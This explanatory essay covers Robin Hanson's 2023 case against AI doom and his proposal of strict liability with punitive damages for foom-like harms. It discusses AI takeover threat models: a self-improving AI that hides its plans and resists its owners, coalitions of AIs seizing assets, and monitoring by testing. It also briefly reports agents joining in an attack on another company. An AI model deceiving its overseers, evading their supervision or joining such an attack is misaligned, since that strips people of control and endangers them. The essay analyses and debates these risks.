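# Robin Hanson's case that AIs are our descendants, and his proposal of liability instead of an AI pause

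## The 2023 dispute and the terms it uses

In 2023 the American economist Robin Hanson published four short texts on the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity. He argued that this is mostly a fear of the future in general, since human descendants would also eventually hold values that people today would find alien. He expected AI to improve step by step, at many firms at once, and thought it very unlikely that one machine would suddenly take over the world. While others asked governments to halt AI development, Hanson proposed that the owners of AIs should pay for the harm their systems do, with extra payments for harms that look like the start of a catastrophe.

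If fear of AI is mostly misplaced, as Hanson argues, a pause would give up large benefits to prevent something improbable. A liability rule that takes effect only when an AI has harmed someone would give up little in that case, and it would still give developers a reason to be careful if the fear proves justified.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and "foom"

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. His faculty page there, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, the last of the four texts, he describes himself as a professional AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Much of his academic work concerns prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He also writes about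 the distant future, and was telling audiences long before ChatGPT that it would look strange to them. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by software copies of human brains.

Hanson and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about AI in late 2008, when both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. In a long series of posts, they debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom", as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* calls it. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. On this account, the leap would happen very fast and in one place, and nobody could do much about it once it began. Because nobody could predict when or where it would begin, the only safe time to work on the problem was in advance. Hanson accepted that the conclusion followed from the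 scenario, but he thought Yudkowsky had overestimated the scenario's probability, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. They debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the whole exchange as a book.

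Foom is a scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it overpowers everyone else, including other AIs. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette, Hanson allows that an economy dominated by AI might grow so fast that living people would see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. But he rejects the idea that a single AI would get far ahead of all the rest. He does not rule out superintelligent machines, which surprised a blogger at Econlib who otherwise took his side.

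By 2023, Hanson had added more parts to his description of foom. The scenario in *Foom Liability*, the third of the four texts, begins when someone sets an AI the task of improving itself. The AI finds a secret and hugely effective method that works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps producing gains over many orders of magnitude. It becomes an agent with broad aims of its own, and those aims change radically as it grows. Its owners notice nothing, or do nothing, until it can hide its plans from them or resist them. It then kills everyone. The 2008 question covers roughly the first half of this story. The rest concerns values and supervision, so someone could believe that one AI could race ahead of the others and still doubt that it would turn murderous or that its owners would miss the change.

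### Spring 2023

By 2023 the debate had a larger audience. OpenAI, an American company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Hanson wrote in April that the best AIs now seemed to pass the Turing test, since people mostly could not tell them from humans in conversation. He also thought they were still weak and had a long way to go before they had a big economic effect.

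In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk according to New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Hanson wrote in Quillette that ten thousand people had signed it. Yudkowsky went further, calling in *Time* magazine for a complete and indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research. He thought that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He had made the same case on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. According to the blog post *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future* (2023), his argument surprised the hosts and scared them badly. They later had Hanson on to give the other side.

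Hanson gave the same answer to demands for a six-month pause and for a permanent shutdown. He wrote that AIs were not yet powerful enough to do much harm, and that nobody knew enough about the structure and uses of future AIs to fix their problems in advance. He thought it made more sense to wait until people could picture those problems concretely. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that working on them early was like asking people in the year 1000 to start work on nuclear war or social media addiction.

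The analogy works only if dangerous AI is far away, or at least gives warning before it arrives. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. In August 2023 he still thought AIs were "at least decades" from being able to replace humans on most job tasks. Anyone who expects foom has no reason to follow the advice to wait, because the first clear sign of trouble would come when it was already too late to act. The 2023 policy dispute therefore depended on the 2008 question about foom, even where neither side mentioned it.

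At the end of May, another public statement, whose signatories included the leaders of the biggest AI laboratories, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, followed it with more concrete proposals, and legal liability for harms from AI was first on the list, according to the June newsletter *AI #15*. The Center was concerned with harms such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, and it also wanted closer regulation and human oversight. Hanson also proposed liability, but he aimed his version at foom.

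Hanson distrusted the regulation that officials were then preparing. In a remark quoted in the newsletter, he predicted that less than 20% of its energy, attention and political capital would go to the biggest issues, which he took to be extinction and AIs taking most jobs. The newsletter's author disagreed, arguing that rules should be judged by their effects and that a rule may still help even if its drafters spent most of their time on something else. The author was also unsure whether milder measures, including liability, would provide most of the protection needed against extinction or almost none.

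### Hanson's four texts

"AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future" came first. Hanson published it on Overcoming Bias, by then his personal blog, no later than 15 April 2023, when he added a line pointing to a newer essay. In the post, he claims that faster cultural change would soon give people descendants with very different values, beliefs and behaviour, with or without AI.

Hanson's newer essay, "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", appeared in the online magazine Quillette on 14 April. It discusses the fears one at a time, from those he finds most reasonable to those he finds most overwrought. He calls the general attitude "othering", which means treating a group with suspicion or hostility because it is different. The future he thinks most likely is ordinary, lawful capitalism with many organisations supplying many AIs. Law and competition push these organisations to make their AIs behave, and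 when an AI misbehaves, its makers and their customers suffer most of the harm. His later proposal grew out of one exception he makes to this. Where such failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, he says lawmakers should plausibly extend liability to cover them, and perhaps require insurance.

Much of the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. An AI is aligned if the people concerned would endorse its values and conduct. A babysitter who takes a feverish child to the doctor, although the parents left no instructions about fevers, is aligned with the parents. In the August essay in Quillette, Hanson wrote that his opponents use "aligned" to mean "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled", which is a much stricter standard than anyone applies to a babysitter. The difference matters to his argument because an AI could fail the strict standard and still be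 one that people could live beside, and an objection to mind control does not apply to the milder standard.

Hanson's post "Foom Liability" is undated, but it appeared on his blog *Overcoming Bias* between 26 May, when the front page did not yet list it, and 29 June, when another blogger replied to it. Hanson says there that he worries less than some people about extreme AI scenarios in the near term, but that he does not want policy to depend on his own or anyone else's estimate of the risk. He wanted a rule that would bring large benefits if the risk of foom is high and impose low costs if, as he believes, it is low. As a compromise, he proposed strict liability for certain harms done through AI, with damages that rise by a formula the more a case resembles foom. Yudkowsky, his opponent of fifteen years, commented that he could see such a regime "actually helping" if governments enforced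 it worldwide.

The last text, "AIs Will Be Our Mind Children", appeared in Quillette on 6 August 2023. Its main claim is that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", so an instinct to fight them because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake. It also contains Hanson's plainest statement of what societies lose through restraint. He writes that they have held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and creative financial assets, and that without those restraints there might have been a few more accidents but a better world overall. This judgement concerns accidents that people survive and learn from, so it applies to AI only if people could also survive and learn from the worst AI accident, which his opponents deny.

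Hanson has continued to write about the subject. The archive of his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, lists a post called "Don't Other AIs" dated 25 September 2026, among many others on how cultures go wrong.

### Liability and damages

Someone who is liable for a harm owes the victim payment for it. Legal systems differ over when someone is liable, and the two standards that matter for Hanson's proposal are negligence and strict liability.

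Under negligence, people must pay for harm they cause only if they took too little care. A driver who hits a parked car while reading a text must pay for the repair, but a careful driver who slides into the same car on invisible ice may owe nothing. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause no matter how careful they were. The owner of a pet tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was strong.

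In *Foom Liability*, Hanson uses the examples of cars, tigers and dynamite to explain why the law applies strict liability to some activities and not others. Everyone knows roughly what careful driving looks like, so a court can tell whether a driver was careful enough. The proper level of care is harder to judge for unfamiliar activities, and under strict liability the court doesn't have to judge it. Hanson thinks the care needed to prevent foom is clearly hard to judge in this way.

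Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, so a cyclist who breaks a shop window that costs $300 to replace owes the shopkeeper $300. Punitive damages are added to that sum as a deterrent, and courts usually reserve them for outrageous conduct. If a landlord wrongly keeps a $200 deposit from every tenant and only one tenant in five goes to court, repaying that tenant $200 still leaves him with a large profit. Ordering him to pay her $1,000, of which $800 is punitive, removes the profit. Hanson wants punitive damages for the same reason, that some harms will never lead to a penalty and the penalties that are imposed must make up for those that are not.

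Compensation is also a weak remedy for enormous harms. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible. (Tort law lets people sue for injuries outside any contract.) Weil too proposes punitive damages as a remedy.

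Hanson would also require those responsible for possible harms greater than their wealth to carry liability insurance, as many countries require of drivers, so that they can prove in advance that they could pay. Liability could therefore be expensive even if nothing goes wrong, since insurers charge premiums before any harm occurs. If insurers refused to cover a line of research, or charged more than the researchers could pay, the requirement would in effect ban that research.

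The blogger who replied on 29 June, in a post also called *Foom Liability* (2023), had this reaction at first and classed the proposal as close to a total ban on the most advanced AI. On further thought he came to prefer it, modestly, to any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt. He reasoned that whoever has to pay for accidents has better incentives to study the risks than politicians or committees of industry representatives do, and he saw less danger that established firms would use liability to shut out competitors. He thought an insurance rule would be only a little harder to put into practice than a pause. He gave it only a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, but he thought the situation so precarious that this still struck him as "a great deal".

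## Gradual, widely shared growth against a single runaway AI

### Many small innovations

Hanson expects distributed growth, in which many firms and AIs make many small innovations and none gets far ahead. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 podcast interview with Richard Hanania, he explained that one innovation usually makes a modest difference to one region or industry, and that the world's progress is the sum of a great many of them. He wrote in Quillette that single breakthroughs only rarely shaped even fast periods such as the industrial revolution and the computer age.

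He also has an economic reason to expect this to continue. Investors spend where a dollar buys the most improvement, until the returns fall to what they could earn elsewhere. For one project to outgrow the rest of the world, it would have to find a much easier way of doing something important that everybody else had missed. Hanson does not think an AI's ability to improve itself would be enough. A large corporation can do far more than any individual and works constantly at improving itself, yet no corporation has taken over the world. Hanania offered the example of Walmart, which has goals, data and money but also has competitors.

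Hanania then objected that humans improve things vastly faster than chimpanzees do, so minds much smarter than ours might outpace us by as much. Hanson answered that some firms already have smarter employees than others, and that an investor who bought shares only in the smartest firms would earn no more than anyone else. This is a good reply about differences between firms, but Hanania was asking about a gap as wide as the one between species, and stock markets have never included firms that far apart in intelligence.

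Rivals would also affect how AIs behave. Yudkowsky fears that a powerful enough AI, told to copy a strawberry molecule by molecule, might wreck the world in the process. Hanson told Hanania that this assumes there is only one such AI. If there were a million, each would have to make its strawberry without angering the others. In Quillette he adds that suppliers test and monitor their AIs closely, because testing is cheap and the suppliers are liable for the damage. The worst failures would then resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and would seldom threaten the rest of the world.

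In Hanson's account of distributed growth, AIs and the people who own them, or who own the hardware, energy and land AIs need, would grow richer relative to everyone else. If the change came suddenly, most people could lose their ability to earn a living, and without enough charity most might starve. He thinks this is not the most likely outcome but is likely enough to plan for, and he suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of those assets if AIs suddenly take most jobs.

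### What foom would require

Hanson thinks foom improbable because so many things would have to happen together. The scenario from *Foom Liability*, already described, breaks down into seven conditions:

1. a leap in the AI's method of improving itself
2. secrecy
3. usefulness across a very wide range of tasks
4. rapid gains over many orders of magnitude
5. agency
6. radical change in the AI's values
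7. owners who do not notice or act in time

Hanson put the probability of the whole runaway-AI scenario at "much less than one percent", in a passage reproduced by the forum post *[linkpost] “What Are Reasonable AI Fears?” by Robin Hanson, 2023-04-23* (2023). He argues that few technologies advance in one great leap, few improve abilities across the board, and few powerful ones stay secret within a single project for long. A technology with all three features would be rarer still. He adds that capable AIs need not turn into agents, since most useful computer systems are specialised tools. He also finds it hard to believe that owners who heavily test a very profitable AI would miss a radical change in its values.

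All seven conditions together can be unlikely even if no single one is. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. But independence is a strong assumption. The correct figure for each condition is its probability given that the earlier ones hold. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the other six has a 90% chance once those before it hold, the total is 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 27%, which is more than thirty times as high.

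The conditions may make one another more likely. A method that made an AI much better at AI research would tend to keep producing gains, because the improved AI could look for the next improvement. A firm with such a method would have a strong reason to hide it, and people find it harder to supervise a system that has become much more capable than they are. But larger gains are harder to hide from employees, suppliers and rivals, and an AI whose values changed while it was still weak would be easier to catch.

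Hanson's estimate can hold even if the conditions are tightly linked. If the last six each have a 90% chance, the total is below 1% as long as the first has less than about a 1.9% chance. Hanson argues from history that huge leaps are about that rare, so his case against foom rests mostly on that claim, and much less on the number of conditions.

### Conditions that may not be needed

Some readers of the essay thought Hanson's list of conditions was too long. One argued in the comments on the linkpost that an AI's values need not change during its growth, because they may be wrong before the growth begins. Dropping the condition that they change doubles the estimate that treats the conditions as independent, to about 1.6%. The objection also weakens the condition about the owners, who would only have to misjudge the AI from the start instead of overlooking a dramatic change.

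Hanson argues in Quillette that people already face this problem with one another. Employees can behave well in ordinary conditions and deceive when they can get away with it, so employers test them in unusual situations and watch more closely when circumstances change. Commenters disagreed about how far this applies to AI. One thought current methods come nowhere near letting developers choose an AI's values, while another thought GPT-4 already behaved roughly as its makers intended. A third warned that methods that work on deceptive humans may fail on something much more capable. Hanson accepts that an AI doing work its owners cannot easily follow may use its powers for its own benefit, as human managers sometimes do. He notes that economists have found no support for the idea that such abuse grows with the gap in intelligence between owner and agent, but all their evidence comes from human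 agents, where that gap is small.

Another commenter said that agents already existed in 2023, because programmers could build them by calling a language model repeatedly. Later developments have supported this objection. By May 2026, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) described an "explosion in agentic coding tools", which work for people independently over long periods. Working alone for hours on an assigned task is still different from pursuing broad goals of one's own. But if the agency condition is also dropped, the remaining five conditions, at 50% each, have a joint probability of about 3% even if they are independent.

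### Takeover by a coalition

Hanson's estimate of less than one percent applies only to foom. When he polled his Twitter followers, most said that foom was their main fear about AI, but a commenter on the linkpost suspected that many of them also had slower disasters in mind. Hanson discusses one such disaster, an AI revolt, in Quillette. In its mild form, AIs revolt only to own themselves. He thinks humans would lose little in that case, because AIs are easy to copy and competition would keep their wages near subsistence. In what he calls a "grabbier" revolution, a coalition of many AIs and their human allies also seizes other assets, and most humans might then die in the fighting or of hunger.

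This scenario requires no secret breakthrough and no AI far ahead of the rest. Hanson grants that such revolutions have happened before and could happen again with or without AI. Any group that believes it has a temporary majority of force might try one. Working adults could, for example, kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks morality does less to stop people than the punishment and disapproval they expect for breaking the law, and their fear of becoming victims of the next revolution.

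The fear of a second revolution could restrain AIs as well, since a coalition that had robbed the humans might turn on its weaker members. The comparison with retirees is less reassuring. Workers expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in protecting the old from robbery, but no AI will become human. Punishment also depends on who is left to carry it out. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, an essay on Hanson's critique, argues that Hanson takes too much for granted here, because laws that protect humans may not keep working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

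Matthew Barnett defended Hanson in a comment on that essay, dated 10 January 2024. He said Carlsmith had missed one part of the argument, namely that AIs would not necessarily unite against humans. Smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as a group. Barnett concluded that stories of AI takeover should not treat many AIs, or even many copies of one model, as a single agent. He also concluded that an AI planning a violent takeover would have to tell others, any of whom might expose the plan, and that an AI trained to catch deception would have no strong reason to side with a deceiver merely because it was also an AI. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* makes a similar comparison with genetically engineered humans, who Barnett expects would be smarter than other people but would still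 mostly work within existing institutions.

A commenter called Nick K. replied that Barnett was assuming many robustly aligned AIs. Without them, he thought, AIs might well fail to unite, but the result could look much the same to humans. He did not explain how, but people can lose everything in a war between two armies that are not allied. Barnett's case is strongest for AIs that different companies have trained for different purposes. It is weaker for copies of one model, which share their training and might reach the same plan without anyone recruiting them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in a single attack on another company. So distributed growth removes the danger of one AI overpowering all the others and makes secret plots harder, but whether it protects humans depends on how many of the AIs are aligned and who can still enforce the law.

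### The pace and spread of progress since 2022

Progress has been very fast and smooth. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares AIs by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the time a person would need. The figure was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, roughly 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by May 2026. It grew eightfold to tenfold in each full year. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests, has also risen in small steps. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

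This looks much more like Hanson's account than like a sudden leap. The lead has also changed hands, since OpenAI made every model that Clark names for 2022 to 2025 and Anthropic made the one he names for 2026. The two companies have reported similar advances within weeks of each other. Anthropic said that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI said that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days. The measures differ, but neither is evidence that one company is years ahead.

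The same reports are awkward for Hanson in another way, because they concern AIs improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a warning. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. According to the summary published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Developers can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, who would help to build better successors. Years of progress might take months or less. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper also lists limits on hardware, research that resists automation,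 and diminishing returns as things that could prevent this.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Their model concerns algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to train an AI to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable AIs, and more capable AIs help to find better algorithms. The question is whether each round of the loop is stronger than the last when nothing else grows, neither the human workforce nor the supply of computing power. In the model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

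*growth in efficiency for a given growth in research effort × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better efficiency*

For the first quantity they use 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. To keep the process going, those 7 points alone would have to triple research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. The actual gain is the least certain number. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the index rose by 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% per point, and the paper treats the fourfold figure as very likely an overestimate.

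On these figures the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. That supports Hanson for now, but only by a thin margin. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the true value to be rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate would be about 17% per point and the loop would already be above the threshold. Two of the authors work at the research organisation METR, and in a note for it (METR, 2026) they call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

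Even an acceleration need not be foom. It might be confined to work that is easy to check, such as writing faster code or proving theorems, and so not meet Hanson's condition of broad usefulness. It might also stop. If training an AI involves two steps that cost the same, and AIs make one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and progress stalls until someone improves the other step. Growth could also become explosive without any one firm pulling far ahead of the rest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AIs do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Its growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. Hanson does not object in principle to very fast growth of that kind.

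The threshold matters to him for a different reason. It affects whether leads stay short. Suppose two firms have equal outside resources, but one has algorithms twice as efficient as the other's. If a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up further discovery by only 0.5%, the leader's efficiency grows about 0.7 times as fast as its rival's, and the gap closes. If the same gain speeds up discovery by 1.5%, the leader's efficiency grows about 1.4 times as fast, and the gap widens. Firms can narrow a gap by copying one another and hiring one another's staff, and so far they have. But Hanson's historical examples come almost entirely from industries below the threshold, so they are weak evidence about what would happen above it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power. InfoCom reports that Chan and colleagues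 have the same concern, and fear that a small lead could become decisive for one company or state.

Forecasts have moved towards an early acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong records was 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in November 2026, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. These forecasts are judgements, and Clark's company is building the systems in question.

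Some people who expect gradual progress are still worried. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that developers would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

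## The argument that fear of AI is fear of the future

Hanson accepts that even if AI progress stays gradual and no single system takes over, beings whose values people today would reject could still come to control the world. But he argues that this would probably happen without AI too, through ordinary human descendants, so it is not a special reason to fear AI.

### The premises

In the first of his 2023 texts, Hanson leaves AI aside and reasons about human descendants alone. He makes three assumptions and draws two conclusions from them:

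1. Humans are culturally plastic, so people with much the same biology can hold very different values.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technical and economic change.
3. Those rates will rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.
4. Our descendants will therefore probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. They will be unaligned with us.
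5. If this happens soon enough, some of those descendants may well live at the same time as us, come into conflict with us and be the stronger side.

The world economy now doubles in a little under twenty years. At fifty times that rate, it would double in less than five months.

Hanson describes one possible kind of unaligned human in *On Evolved Values*. Evolution favours creatures that leave more descendants, but people usually don't have this as their goal, only a mess of habits and desires that happened to produce children in the past. Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. A human who saw friendship and music only as means to a larger family would seem very strange to most people today.

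Hanson's conclusion about AI depends on the parity premise, the claim that AIs will not differ in kind from future humans in how far their values depart from ours or in how dangerous they are to us. He defends it by listing three main differences between this default future and foom. First, the descendants in foom come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, which he doubts can matter much. Second, foom assumes much faster change, which he finds implausible. Third, a single runaway AI is less likely than a whole changing world to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans.

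Hanson takes the difference over property rights seriously. If those rights survive, older minds might retire and live off their investments while their successors run things. But he says this is far from assured if culture changes very fast, even without foom. A reader of the post objected that he had left out the most obvious difference, that all humans die in the foom scenario. Hanson says elsewhere that losing property can lead to death, but a poor retirement and extinction are different dangers, and the parity premise is partly about danger.

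Most people who responded to Hanson said they worried far more about unaligned AIs than unaligned humans, because humans would still share much more of what we value. He thought they could not explain why. He also pointed out that they assumed human descendants would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, however fast culture changed. He wrote, "Ask yourself how sure you are of that."

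In an older post, quoted by a commenter in a discussion that the forum writer bgarfinkel started, Hanson granted that AIs could in principle have any values. But he expected that in practice, at least at first, they would take on social roles close to those of humans. So the parity premise is a prediction about the AIs people will build.

### A thousand years in a decade

Hanson imagines a world where culture changes as much in a decade as it would in a thousand years at today's rates, a hundredfold speed-up. At the fiftyfold rate in his third assumption, the same change would take twenty years.

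The last thousand years give some idea of the size of such a change. In 1025, slavery was lawful across much of the world, and kings and lords ruled by right of birth. The Christian church condemned lending at interest, and three years earlier the king of France had burned a group of people at Orléans for heresy. Most people today would find much of this repugnant, and someone from 1025 would probably have been just as shocked by legal divorce, open atheism and women judges.

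A woman who is sixty when the fast decade begins might find, at seventy, that her younger neighbours think of her opinions about marriage or eating meat much as she thinks of a medieval slave market. Those neighbours would also run the courts and the hospitals. The last millennium understates how much values could change, because for most of it they changed more slowly than they do now.

But people in 1025, like people now, loved their children, mourned their friends and resented cheats. One participant in the discussion with bgarfinkel thought the values of humans 150,000 years ago, humans now and even Hanson's brain emulations were not that different on a more absolute scale. On this view, a thousand years of change might produce descendants who shock us but whose world would still have some value to us.

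### How fast values change

The evidence for cultural plasticity is good. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* describes humans as genetically fairly homogeneous but extraordinarily diverse in culture. Surveys also show that values can shift within decades, which is much too fast for genetic evolution to be the cause.

The largest source is the World Values Survey, in which researchers have asked people in dozens of countries many of the same questions since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They compared national averages on 40 questions and found that countries had moved apart on 27 of them. The spread between countries grew most on homosexuality, by 141%. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of respondents who called obedience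 an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Over the same period, the average Australian rating of divorce, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), rose from 0.45 to 0.74.

At a hundred times the speed, the Australian change would take less than five months. But all these answers come from humans, so they show only the range of variation humans have reached so far. Hanson said he sees no obvious limits to human plasticity, and bgarfinkel replied that biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values.

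The evidence that cultural change tracks economic change is weaker. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar income per person have held similar values for the last 40 years, which fits Hanson's assumption. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on culture, reports that emancipative values, which put the individual's freedom above obedience to the group, have risen in almost all the nations surveyed, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones.

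However, Hanson assumes that fast growth brings fast value change, and a link between wealth and values does not show this. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, Jackson and Medvedev found that the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about level, although several Asian economies grew extremely fast in those decades. The divergence between countries also levelled off in the later rounds of the survey. Growth seems to be only one of several influences on values, and a country's values have become easier to predict from those of its neighbours.

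Hanson's forecast also depends on whether economic growth drives changes in values. If it does, a burst of growth should bring a burst of cultural change, but if values drive growth, it may not. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, tried to establish which came first in 109 nations over the twentieth century. They used the answers of people born in each decade as a record of earlier values, because detailed surveys go back only to 1990. They found that a rise in secular and rational values predicted later growth in income per person, but income growth did not predict later changes in values.

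*Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century* similarly concludes that economic growth did not cause the decline of religion. Something else may have caused both, but the paper argues that it was probably not technology, since religion would be unlikely to respond to a new technology before income did. The political scientist Christian Welzel found influence in both directions across 49 nations, according to *Cultures and Persons*. All of these results concern the last century or so, when economies grew by a few percent a year. Over much longer periods, bgarfinkel thinks technology came first. In his view, people took up farming and only afterwards became keener on slavery and hierarchy. He guesses that the average societies of 10,000 BC and 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much without technical and economic change. He calls this an intuition, but it fits Hanson's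 argument better than the survey evidence does.

The method used by Ruck and colleagues works because people form their values in the first few decades of life and then mostly keep them, relative to people born earlier or later. Much cultural change therefore happens as the young replace the old, which would still take decades in an economy that doubled every five months. For human values to change fifty times as fast, adults would have to change their minds at an unprecedented speed. The economist Nathan Nunn writes that cultural traits evolve slowly, so they can become a poor fit when the world around them changes.

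This limit would not apply to minds that people can copy and speed up. Hanson expects such minds to eventually include emulations of human brains, which he regards as far more human than other AIs. His forecast is more plausible if these emulations count among our human descendants, but much less so for people born and raised in the usual way.

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, a study of the archaeological record, found that measured rates of cultural change are higher over short intervals than long ones. For example, if a custom disappears and then returns, a researcher would measure a large change after twenty years but none after a century. The study concludes that this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in recent periods. Speeding up five months of change in Australian opinion a hundredfold and repeating it for a decade would therefore probably overstate how far values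 would move. The study also found that culture changes significantly faster than biology even after correcting for this effect, as Hanson would expect.

The fiftyfold speed-up is the least tested of his assumptions. He says past trends and the best theories both support it, and that his argument holds even if one ignores AI. Yet AI and brain emulation are the main proposed ways to make an economy grow that fast. If AI causes the acceleration, halting AI would also slow the change in human values, so a person who feared both would have good reason to halt AI first.

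### "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?"

Hanson returned to the argument in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objected that their reasoning proved "way too much". An argument proves too much if its reasoning would also establish something plainly false.

He summarises the book's case in two parts. The first is that it is hard to predict what a mind will want in new circumstances from how it was trained or evolved. It would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, or sex with contraception. Likewise, nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful enough to kill us, and killing us would help them achieve most of the things they could want. The second is that joy, and anything else of value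 in a mind, is rare among possible minds, so training is unlikely to produce it, and a future that belongs to AIs will contain little of value.

Hanson then applies this argument to any descendants whom selection or training has changed. It divides all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". Since we cannot predict what they will want, and they will be more powerful than us, the argument says we should expect them to kill us. We must therefore stop any large, changed group from ever existing, including our own distant grandchildren. He expects readers to reject this conclusion, and so to reject some part of the argument.

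Hanson particularly doubts that joy is rare among minds, that past training tells us nothing about later behaviour, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. He thinks joy is probably common, and that there might be a long period in which people respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

Others have argued about whether the results of training can be predicted. In the discussion under a copy of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder said that a taste for ice cream was predictable. Evolution gives animals simple ways of detecting useful things, such as sweetness for food, and a simple detector will also respond to imitations. If so, developers could foresee many of the ways training will go wrong. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for sweets but not for peacocks' tails, or for poetry, chess and monasticism. Another participant quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who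 compares AIs to dogs, which breeders have made meek and friendly by controlling which of them reproduce. Dogs are good evidence that selection can produce a predictable temperament, but poor evidence about creatures that become stronger than their breeders.

The parallel between AIs and other descendants is weakest when it comes to human history. Over hundreds of generations, descendants have changed, but they have not usually killed their parents. This gives people some basis for predicting how their grandchildren will treat them, but they have no such record for AIs. Someone can therefore agree that it would be absurd to fear all descendants in this way and still hold that AIs are unpredictable enough to fear. Hanson's objection refutes the book only if the parity premise is true.

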